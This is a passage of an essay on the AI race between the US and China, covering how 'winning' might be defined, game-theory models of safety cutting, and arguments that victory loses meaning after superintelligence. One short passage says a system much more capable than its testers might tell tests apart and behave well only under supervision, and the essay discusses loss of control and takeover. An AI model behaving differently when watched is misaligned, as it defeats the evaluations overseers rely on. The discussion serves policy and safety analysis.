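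Many people would put the finish line at AGI, which has no agreed threshold. The journalist Jan Krikke objects in Asia Times that the line therefore moves whenever a new model comes out. A contract can set a fixed threshold. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but a company might reach that figure by selling a very large number of ordinary AI office assistants, and its success wouldn't stop a rival from earning $100 billion the following year.

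### Power over every rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think that only a decisive strategic advantage could clearly serve as the finish line of an AI race. Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A country with a slightly better army or a company with the best-selling chatbot doesn't have such an advantage.

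Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known case that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. Aschenbrenner (2024) compares the likely gap with the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. That lead took decades to build, but he thinks a similar one might take about a year if machines could do the research. According to *Situational Awareness*, AI Law Wiki's summary of his essay, he also thinks a lead of even months could be overwhelming.

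This account of the stakes is coherent, but the winner might have trouble knowing that it had won. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. If informed people still couldn't settle this nearly 70 years later, a president probably couldn't have in 1945.

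In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion dollars could become a thousand times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He concluded that a small group would need a very fast change in capabilities, preferably one that surprised everybody else. Budgets have grown since 2014. Meta alone plans to spend more than $135 billion in 2026, so it would need a much smaller gain in productivity to match the world's militaries.

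An advantage can also expire. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A government could confirm that its rivals had surrendered, but it would find it much harder to rule out a secret project that might reverse the result in two years.

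Bostrom's definition still makes sense after superintelligence exists, because someone or something could then have the power to overrule everyone else. The definition doesn't require the holder of that power to be the country that built the machine, or to be human. It also leaves open what the holder would do next, which the essayist Gwern Branwen raises by asking "then what?"

### Getting there before a particular rival

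Some advocates of racing mainly want to prevent someone else from ruling the world. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's fear that if China reached superintelligence first, it might set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk that AI poses. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance as warning that if America paused, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

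People who don't think well of their own government can still find this persuasive if they think the rival's would be worse and that whoever gets superintelligence first could make its position permanent. Under those assumptions, losing the race would be terrible even if winning it weren't especially pleasant.

In this kind of race, failure is easy to recognise, but success only means that the rival has not reached the finish line. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. When he learned at the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up, he considered the race over and left. His colleagues kept working for other reasons, and the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan in August 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

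Building superintelligence first doesn't by itself stop the rival from building it second. To stop its rivals, the winner needs the kind of power over them that Bostrom described. Otherwise it has to stay ahead indefinitely. The aim of denying China this power would also be met if nobody built superintelligence. So someone with only that aim has a reason to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, but needs a further argument for building an American one. The usual argument is that China will build its own whatever anyone else does.

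Once superintelligence exists, this definition becomes a comparison between a world shaped by the American machine and one shaped by the Chinese machine. The comparison is easy if both machines do exactly what their governments want and the governments keep wanting what they want now. Alexander doubts that it would stay easy. He argues that Xi Jinping puts people in camps because he fears a revolt, and that this reason would disappear because nobody could revolt against a ruler with superhuman machines. This seems too optimistic about why rulers hurt people, although Alexander makes an exception for sadists. Stalin was still imprisoning people at the height of his power, when he had little left to fear from them.

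### Market share and technical standards

The official American definition of winning is more ordinary. The White House's *AI Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The argument has some merit. If most countries build their hospital and banking software on American chips and models, American companies earn the money, other countries follow American technical rules, and switching to a competitor becomes expensive.

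In June 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, told an Amazon conference that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, "That means that we won", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that in September Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said "the metric is market share" and suggested counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

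This is the easiest kind of victory to recognise, but people would still have to choose what to count. Suppose a bank in Brazil runs a Chinese model on American chips. America is winning there by Sacks's measure, but China is winning if Krishnan counts tokens by the model that produced them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which examines each layer of the industry separately, warns that even the metrics keep shifting. Krishnan's count would also be very hard to do inside China.

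Sacks has also used other signs of success and failure. In July 2026, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Sacks blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But the company behind Kimi K3 planned to let anyone download and run it, so its success could easily increase demand for American chips.

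A country can also lose market share after gaining it. America could have 80 percent of global computing in 2030 and 60 percent in 2032, and the competition would still be going on. Sacks seemed to welcome something like this in August 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him calling the state of AI a "Goldilocks" situation, in which five large American companies were competing. Having several strong competitors suits a country that wants a large market share, but it makes it harder to argue that whoever is first gets everything.

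Market share would be a much less useful measure of a country's power once superintelligence existed. It is useful now because customers have money, sellers want it, and governments can regulate both. If machines ran most of the economy, an inspector could still count the American chips, but she couldn't tell from the count who was making the decisions.

### A lead to bargain with

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed a different use for a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the best hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted its terms. As more countries joined, even hostile states would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The lead might be temporary, but the coalition could use it to reach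 a lasting arrangement.

His position has partly changed since. In September 2025 he still argued against selling American chips to China, even older ones, because they help improve Chinese models. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for global cooperation. The two positions are compatible if a lead makes it safe to slow down. Aschenbrenner also thinks a healthy lead would be decisive for safety, since a country two years ahead could spend much more time making its systems controllable than a country two months ahead.

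The coalition could tell it had succeeded if other countries signed an agreement, but it would be harder to tell when its lead was large enough to start negotiating. Four months passed between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's, and few important treaties have been negotiated that quickly. A leader that keeps waiting for a better bargaining position may lose its lead. A rival that expects the terms to get worse has a reason to speed up before negotiations begin.

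Whether the bargain would survive superintelligence depends on its terms and on whether anyone could enforce them. In 1899, delegates at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar kind, for five years. That wording covered powered aeroplanes, although nobody had yet flown one and the delegates couldn't foresee them in detail. But when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, several great powers didn't want to keep it and declined to sign.

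### A machine that does what its makers intend

The remaining definition counts the winner as the first to build a very capable system that is also aligned, meaning that it acts as its designers or users intend. By this definition, a company that built a superintelligence and then lost control of it would not have won.

Advocates of racing have a serious argument. If a careless developer is eventually going to build a dangerous system, a careful developer who gets there first might help defend everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing but describe another argument for it. Safety research may depend on the most advanced models, because researchers need capable systems to study and the systems might do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

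American policy doesn't consistently aim at this kind of victory. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed must have a different goal.

Success in an AI race is particularly hard to recognise. The builders could sincerely announce that they had won and be wrong, because good behaviour under supervision doesn't show what a system will do without it. Testers can try more situations, but a system much more capable than its testers might be able to tell which situations are tests.

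This definition at least still applies after superintelligence exists, since people wrote it with that case in mind. But it gives only a weak reason to care who comes first. If the safe method works, it should work for several teams. Alexander says in a footnote that he would rather have everyone cooperate in using it, and that a race won by "the good guys" is the second-best outcome.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

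The definitions of winning differ in how much worse it is to lose than to win, which affects how much danger competitors will accept. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this effect.

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

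c − s

so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems never get built.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that might think a rival's safe win is even worse than that. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

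Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is about εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

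se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and there is an even chance of disaster. With five teams the safety level falls to 0.2. If the two teams cut their enmity to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to deter the runner-up. If its lead in capability is Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level lower by more than Δ. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. When the top two teams are equally capable, Δ is 0 and neither takes any precautions.

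In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when µ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the 2013 report.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
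| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Companies that publish benchmark scores and watch leaderboards know a lot about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

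Later models don't all reach the same conclusions about information. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes conditions in which public knowledge of capabilities makes people better off. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) lets the players wait until they understand a technology better, or use a weaker version that they already understand, which is more realistic than having them choose s once at the start. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 report, objected that developers need some kinds of safety to make a product that works. Where that is true, those precautions don't slow a team down, and the score c − s is wrong.

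### Two teams, careful or hasty

A smaller example with illustrative numbers shows more directly how the value of winning affects the game. Two equally capable teams each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful team's AI is safe with probability 0.9 and a hasty team's with probability 0.5. A hasty team always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. The values of winning, losing and disaster are the same as in the model above.

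If e = 1 and both teams are careful, your team gets something only when it wins and its AI is safe, so its expected payoff is

½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0 = 0.45

If e = 0.5, the rival's safe win is also worth something, and the payoff is

½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675

The other combinations work in the same way.

| Your team | Rival | Chance of disaster | Your payoff if e = 1 | Your payoff if e = 0.5 |
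|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Hasty | Careful | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | Hasty | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With e = 1, your team does better by being hasty whatever the rival does. It gets 0.5 instead of 0.45 against a careful rival, and 0.25 instead of 0 against a hasty one. The rival reasons the same way, so both are hasty and each gets 0.25 instead of 0.45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had been careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same kind of table to represent the view of people who favour racing, then argue that it misdescribes the situation.

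With e = 0.5, a team facing a careful rival gets 0.675 by being careful and 0.5 by being hasty. Mutual care is therefore stable, and neither team needs a treaty to keep it careful. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual care is stable for any e below 8/9. But mutual haste is stable too, since a team facing a hasty rival gets 0.375 by being hasty and 0.25 by being careful. Each team has to believe that the other will be careful. That takes some trust, but it is easier to arrange than escaping a prisoner's dilemma.

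The enmity figure, e, depends heavily on how winning is defined. Someone who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent totalitarian rule may put e close to 1. Someone who wants 80 percent of the world's computing power should put it close to 0, because the loser of that contest still has an economy, an army and a living population. At e = 0.1, a team facing a careful rival gets 0.855 by being careful, and it would be foolish to accept an even chance of disaster in exchange for a certain win. Alexander's view that Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg would all be tolerable rulers of an aligned singularity also implies a low e.

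The teams may hold different views, and a single very frightened team can make the outcome worse for both. Suppose that the rival has e = 1 and your team has e = 0.5. The rival will be hasty whatever your team does, and against a hasty rival your team also does better by being hasty. Your team would then race for a prize that it didn't think was worth the risk, because the rival thought it was.

The threat of a worse disaster encourages caution at first, because it lowers e, the loss from a rival's win as a share of the loss from a disaster. But once the rival is hasty, the chance of disaster in the table is 50% whatever your team does, so the size of the disaster no longer affects your decision, and being hasty at least gives you a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more elaborate model, where players race however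 large the shared catastrophe is. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology, and they can end up developing it recklessly even if they value winning much less than they fear being wiped out.

None of these models shows how a team should estimate e. Scott could have made a fair guess at how disappointing it would be to reach the South Pole second. To estimate e for superintelligence, a government would have to compare a world with its rival's machine to a world with its own.

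## The argument that winning is undefined

A government can't compare a world run by its own superintelligence with a world run by its rival's unless it has some way of judging such worlds. If Vinge is right about the singularity, it may not have one. That suggests an argument against the whole idea of winning:

1. To win is to reach an end state that is better for the winner, by a standard that somebody can state beforehand.
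2. The goal of the AI race is the singularity, or the superintelligence that brings it about.
3. Nobody can understand what follows the singularity well enough to apply any such standard.
4. So "winning" the AI race has no defined content.

This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the writers who come closest to it states all of it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern comes close to the first premise by asking supporters of a race to say plainly what success would look like. The second premise fits Meta and OpenAI, whose leaders say they are building superintelligence. It fits the White House less well, because David Sacks said he would count 80 percent of the world's computing power as a victory.

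The third premise would follow from the strong claim that humans cannot understand a superhuman world at all, but by 1998 Vinge held that claim only as an intuition. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks how people could control something they "can neither understand nor predict". His point is about control, though, and he does predict the aftermath, saying that the future would belong to the machines.

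Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A standard can have a clear meaning even when nobody can apply it. "The heavier of these two locked safes" refers to one safe even if nobody can lift either. For "winning" to be undefined, the words in the standard would have to stop making sense after the singularity. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of this was "five o'clock on the sun". The time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky, so on the sun itself there is no time of day to measure.

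A government that doesn't know whether winning the race would leave it better off can look for evidence, but no evidence could answer the question if "better off" has no meaning after the singularity.

### Vinge's best possible singularity

Vinge gives the best reason to think that the words might stop making sense. Near the end of his 1993 essay, he supposes that people could arrange the singularity however they liked. They might ask to become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. Those who preferred to stay as they were would ask for kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of "godlike slaves". He thinks this world would fit many of our happiest dreams, but that from another angle it would look much like the worst case he described earlier.

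Humanity could survive in that worst case. Vinge thought this might be scarier than extinction, because a superhuman world could still have uses for human-level minds. Some might run inside machines or as minor parts of larger minds. Others might seem very human but have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. The best and worst cases resemble each other because in both, small minds can become parts of larger ones. Whether a person has joined a greater mind or become a component of it may depend on where the self ends, and Vinge expected that boundary to keep moving.

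Victories have lost their meaning in a similar way before, though slowly. The Normans clearly won at Hastings in October 1066. By 1500 the descendants of both sides had been intermarrying for centuries and spoke one language, so it made little sense to ask which side was ahead. If Americans, Chinese and machines merged in the way Vinge imagined, "America won" could lose its meaning within a few years.

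Still, Vinge hoped that at least one standard might survive, a rule he remembered from I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. People who stayed human would probably notice if the superhuman minds broke this rule, because they would be hungry or in pain. But they might never find out whether they were really in charge, since Vinge allowed that they might only appear to be. So good treatment seems to be a standard that people could state now and apply later, which may not be true of human rule.

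Vinge's 1998 suggestion that people might attain any goal they could state and measure is also a problem for the third premise. If he was right, a country could easily define victory as completing a list of goals, such as eliminating cancer, giving everybody a large house and building a city on Mars. After completing the list, however, it would still face his question about what to do next.

John Stuart Mill faced a personal version of this problem in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20. He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for happened at once, and admitted that he wouldn't. He was miserable for months, then found other things to care about, including Wordsworth's poetry. Because his goals were clear, he could see that reaching them wouldn't be enough. A country that had achieved all its goals would have won by its own standard, but it might have no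 standard left for judging the next thousand years.

### Choosing what nobody can value beforehand

L. A. Paul, who wrote about the offer to become a vampire, raises a related problem about a more ordinary decision. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that nobody can rationally choose to have a child based on what they think it will be like. In the usual theory of rational choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. This requires you to know roughly what the outcomes are worth to you.

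Paul borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. She therefore can't tell whether she would find it blissful or terrifying, and can't put a value on leaving the room to see it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because people can learn what it is like only by having it. Paul thinks having a first child is also personally transformative for most parents, meaning that it changes what they care about.

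Paul points out that decision theorists' rules for choosing without knowing how likely the outcomes are don't help someone who doesn't know how good or bad those outcomes would be. The maximin rule, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use it to choose a plain steak over an unfamiliar kind of seafood because she knows roughly how bad a bad seafood dinner is. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't use the rule because he doesn't know how bad Vegemite could taste to him.

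Paul's argument applies equally to people who stay childless because of what they think parenthood would be like. She doesn't conclude that anyone should or shouldn't have children. People can choose rationally on grounds other than what the experience would be like. Farmers once had children because they needed workers, and a tourist could rationally try Vegemite if somebody offered enough money.

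A superhuman world would be a bigger step into the unknown than parenthood. Prospective parents can consult surveys of people who have children, although Paul thinks it would be bizarre for them to follow the averages over their own feelings. No such surveys exist for a singularity because nobody has lived through one. A singularity might also change people's preferences, and they would then have to decide whether to judge the result by their old preferences or their new ones.

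But Paul is writing about choices that depend on what the result will be like to live through, and governments often have other goals. A president who wants to make her country impossible to attack doesn't need to know how it will feel to be alive in 2050. Paul's argument therefore supports the third premise for only one kind of standard, though it may be the kind that most people ultimately care about.

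*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones enough for people to estimate how desirable they would be. Somebody who has never tasted Vegemite can be fairly sure that it won't be worth a year's salary or as bad as a broken leg, and that range is narrow enough for most decisions about whether to try it. The range for a superhuman world might run from paradise to something worse than extinction, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to race.

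### Cluelessness about the long run

Paul's problem is about what an outcome is worth. It can be just as hard to know which outcome an action will lead to. The Oxford philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, starts with something as small as helping an old lady across the road. This delays both of you by a few seconds, which delays other people, and at some point the delays change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the effects of your good deed.

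The good and bad effects probably don't cancel out. If you take n steps at random, each one forwards or backwards, your average distance from the starting point grows in proportion to √n. After 100 steps the average is about 8 steps, and after 10,000 it is about 80. So the unforeseen effects almost certainly matter more than the old lady's safe crossing, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall.

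Greaves thinks this shouldn't worry anybody. For every way that helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that leaving her on the kerb could. These possibilities cancel in a calculation of expected value, even though the actual effects don't, leaving only the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, they don't simply cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction and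 treats cluelessness as a bigger problem than she does.

A superintelligence built in a democracy might serve more people, because voters could object if it didn't, but one built in a hurry to beat a dictatorship might serve nobody. Both points are reasonable, and it isn't obvious how to weigh them against each other.

Greaves considers the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a government scores a good superhuman world at 100, a bad one at −100, and carrying on without superintelligence at 10. If p is the chance that its machine would produce the good world, the expected value of building the machine is

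100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

which is more than 10 only if p is above 0.55. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −20 to 40. Under one rule that Greaves discusses, the government may then do either, and under another it may do neither. The rule she finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible, which might explain why such decisions are so uncomfortable.

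Greaves's problem affects p in this calculation, while Paul's affects the 100 and the −100. A government facing both would be in a bad position to choose. But Greaves also notes that going to war, raising taxes, having children and giving up caffeine have the same structure as her bed-net case. Nobody knows how a tax reform will affect the 23rd century, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes "a successful tax reform" a meaningless phrase. Cluelessness is a reason to be less confident about winning, but it doesn't make "winning" undefined.

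### Then what?

Gwern's challenge doesn't depend on this philosophy. He grants that the United States could plausibly reach AGI a year or two before China, partly because only the United States is racing. China would then know that AGI was possible, learn or steal much of the method, and start racing in earnest. Gwern asks what the United States would do with its millions of AGIs in the meantime.

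It could try to wreck China's AI programmes by hacking them. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, or it could license the technology to China. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern suspects that a government would avoid the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap. He argues that asking the AGIs for ideas wouldn't help if the government had already refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

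Gwern uses the atomic bomb as a historical comparison. He argues that John von Neumann's advice to bomb Moscow before noon was a workable way to keep the American monopoly, but that it was never going to be followed. The monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Gwern's complaint is that the racers have no plan, and they could answer it by producing one. He lists several possible plans himself, so he plainly thinks people can describe the year after victory. In his scenario, the machines follow orders, and Xi Jinping and the United Nations are still there. Amodei's 2024 proposal to use a temporary lead to bargain with other countries at least outlined an answer. The numbered argument, by contrast, implies that no plan could describe success once human models had stopped working. Gwern's complaint is probably more useful, since a government can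 do something about it.

### Whether caution would also lose its point

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that people who could predict nothing would have no reason to try to influence the future. This is a serious problem for the numbered argument, because if nothing can be predicted, safety research is as pointless as racing. Someone who says that winning is meaningless can't consistently warn that a careless winner would make things worse.

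A critic of the race can answer that only building a superintelligence leads into the unknown. A country that never builds one will still have hospitals, elections and arguments about taxes, which people know how to judge. This is a fair answer, but it supports caution only about whether to build a superintelligence. If people really knew nothing about what would follow, they would have no reason to prefer a careful builder to a careless one. A familiar world also isn't always the better choice, since somebody in a burning house may sensibly jump out of a window without knowing what is underneath.

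Vinge thought people had some influence over the outcome. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, who can choose the initial conditions even if it isn't clear which nudge is the right one. Bostrom was more optimistic. He suggested the future might contain a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that the makers of the first superintelligence might plausibly have. Once on a track, the world would move towards whatever arrangement of matter best fulfilled those values.

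On this view, a competitor could define winning as setting the world on a course guided by its own values. It couldn't predict the outcome in detail, but it would know what purpose the outcome was meant to serve. However, few people are sure enough of their values to want them to shape the whole universe. Bostrom's illustration of a superintelligence with one purpose was a machine that turned everything into park benches. Many values that sound better might be nearly as bad if pursued to the same extent.

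Vinge's mild claim, that progress would become qualitatively harder to understand, avoids Bostrom's objection but is too weak to support the third premise. People who found the world very confusing could still judge it by simple standards, such as whether most of them were alive and whether they would go back if they could.

The mild claim may become stronger with time because progress accumulates. If people lost track of a tenth of what they still understood each year, they would follow 90% of what they understand now after one year and about 12% after 20. A standard that worked well at first would gradually turn into guesswork, with no particular date on which it failed.

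### Victories on the near side

A competitor could make victory easy to check by defining it by whether its people are alive and free of a rival's rule on the day the first superintelligence starts work. But meeting that definition would not show whether what follows is good for them.

But those who accept a real chance of disaster to get superintelligence first do so because they expect it to bring lasting safety or prosperity. They can't say whether those benefits will last without making claims about the world after superintelligence arrives.

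This answer is weaker against someone who is trying to escape an immediate defeat. That person knows what success is and doesn't need a long-term plan to pursue it, but should still consider where the escape might lead.

### Putting a number on it

People often calculate with things they understand poorly, and some writers do this with superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people already alive, measured by the length and quality of their lives. In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

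The figure is so high because the possible gain is so large. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If p is the chance that it kills them, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − p) × 1,400 = 40

which gives p ≈ 0.97. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for other considerations, for example that extra years may be worth less to people who already have many. They often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In the version posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors.

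Others reach very different conclusions. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is among the people it is supposed to benefit. The answer evidently depends a great deal on whose lives count and for how much, which arithmetic can't settle.

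These calculations are still a good reply to the third premise, because years of life are a standard that people can state now and count later. The quality of those years is harder to measure. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that people also want things it leaves out, such as living in a world they understand, and Bostrom agreed that they do. If a year in an incomprehensible world is worth much less than a year in this one, the value of the 1,400 years falls by an amount that nobody can estimate. It falls further if the being who enjoys the last of them is hardly the same person, as Vinge feared.

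The competitors who race hardest for superintelligence may also be the ones who have most overrated it. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the highest bidder is usually the one that has overestimated it most. If five bidders make independent, unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

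### Whether losing is easier to define

Aguirre writes that a superhuman AI might or might not treat people well, and he opposes building one anyway. He can do this because at least one possible result, everyone dying, is easy to understand and would clearly be a loss, even though it is hard to say what a good superhuman world would be like.

Vinge understood it too, despite his doubts about good and evil. In the 1998 discussion he imagined two states, each convinced that final victory would go to whoever reached superintelligence first. They spied on each other with better and better technology, and in the last hours of the race both took very big risks. He called it a grim little story and thought it might really end in extinction.

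Even extinction needs a careful definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be dying out too early. If everyone had chosen to change into something else, as in Vinge's best case, the last unaltered human might die without anybody having lost. Some losses might also be worse than extinction, and Vinge's worst case is about as hard to picture as winning. So some outcomes clearly count as losing and others are borderline, but what would come after winning may be entirely unclear.

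Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, recommends a rule based on this difference, called "maxipok". It tells people to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, one that avoids any catastrophe that would ruin humanity's entire future. They can follow it without knowing which OK outcome is best. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that maxipok makes sense as the sole priority only if most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Otherwise, people could also do a lot of good or harm by affecting which values, institutions and holders of power become permanent.

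Being able to define a loss isn't by itself a reason to wait, because people can also die out while waiting. In 1998 Vinge considered self-destruction quite plausible because he feared that weapons of mass destruction would become very widely available. A better reason to wait is that a country can still build the machine later but may be unable to undo building it. Aguirre calls the decision irreversible and wants humanity as a whole to make it deliberately.

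The earlier scores show how much this can matter. With a 60% chance of the good world, building the machine now has an expected value of 200 × 0.6 − 100 = 20, which beats the 10 points for never building it. Now suppose that waiting 20 years costs 5 points, perhaps because people die whom a superintelligence could have saved, but reveals which world the machine would produce. The government will then build it only if the news is good, and the expected value of waiting is

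0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 − 5 = 59

If people learn nothing during the 20 years, the government faces the same choice as before but has lost 5 points, so waiting is worth only 15. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether people would learn anything.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the numbered argument to oppose racing. If no human could ever understand a superhuman world, even 200 years of study would teach people nothing about it, so irreversibility would be no reason to wait. If people could learn enough to judge such a world, the third premise would be false.

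This problem can be avoided, because people might learn about the danger without learning much about the prize. An engineer can find out whether a bridge will hold without knowing what anyone will do on the other side. Similarly, twenty years of research might show that a certain kind of machine was very unlikely to kill everybody, even if it was still as hard as ever to say what living with it would be like. That knowledge would be worth waiting for, and people could use it without defining winning. However, the calculation treats humanity as a single decision-maker, and a country with rivals may not be able to wait 20 years.

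### Defined for how long?

"Undefined" is too strong a word, because it requires every standard to lose its meaning, and "people are alive and treated well" would mean something for as long as there were people. "Underspecified" is a fair description of most of what politicians and company heads have said about winning, including Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", though he could remove some of the vagueness by answering Gwern.

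The version of the argument that best withstands the objections is that winning is defined only for a short time. Being first, owning the most computing power and having no rival all have a clear meaning on the day a superintelligence starts work, and they keep it while the world still has recognisable countries and companies run by people. If the singularity is what Vinge described, that may not be long, and a more careful definition of winning wouldn't make it longer. People who accept a serious risk of disaster usually expect a lasting reward. A one in ten chance of killing everyone might conceivably be worth taking for a thousand good years, but taking it for a good first year would be a terrible decision.

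## Whether the first to arrive would hold the prize

A second criticism of the AI race accepts that winning it is a meaningful idea. When a superintelligence starts work, people will be able to say which company or country built it, and it may still make sense to ask who holds power the next day. These critics think it probably won't be the builder. Their argument doesn't require the future to be incomprehensible, because a bad outcome is fairly predictable if nobody controls the system.

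### Rabbits and ferns

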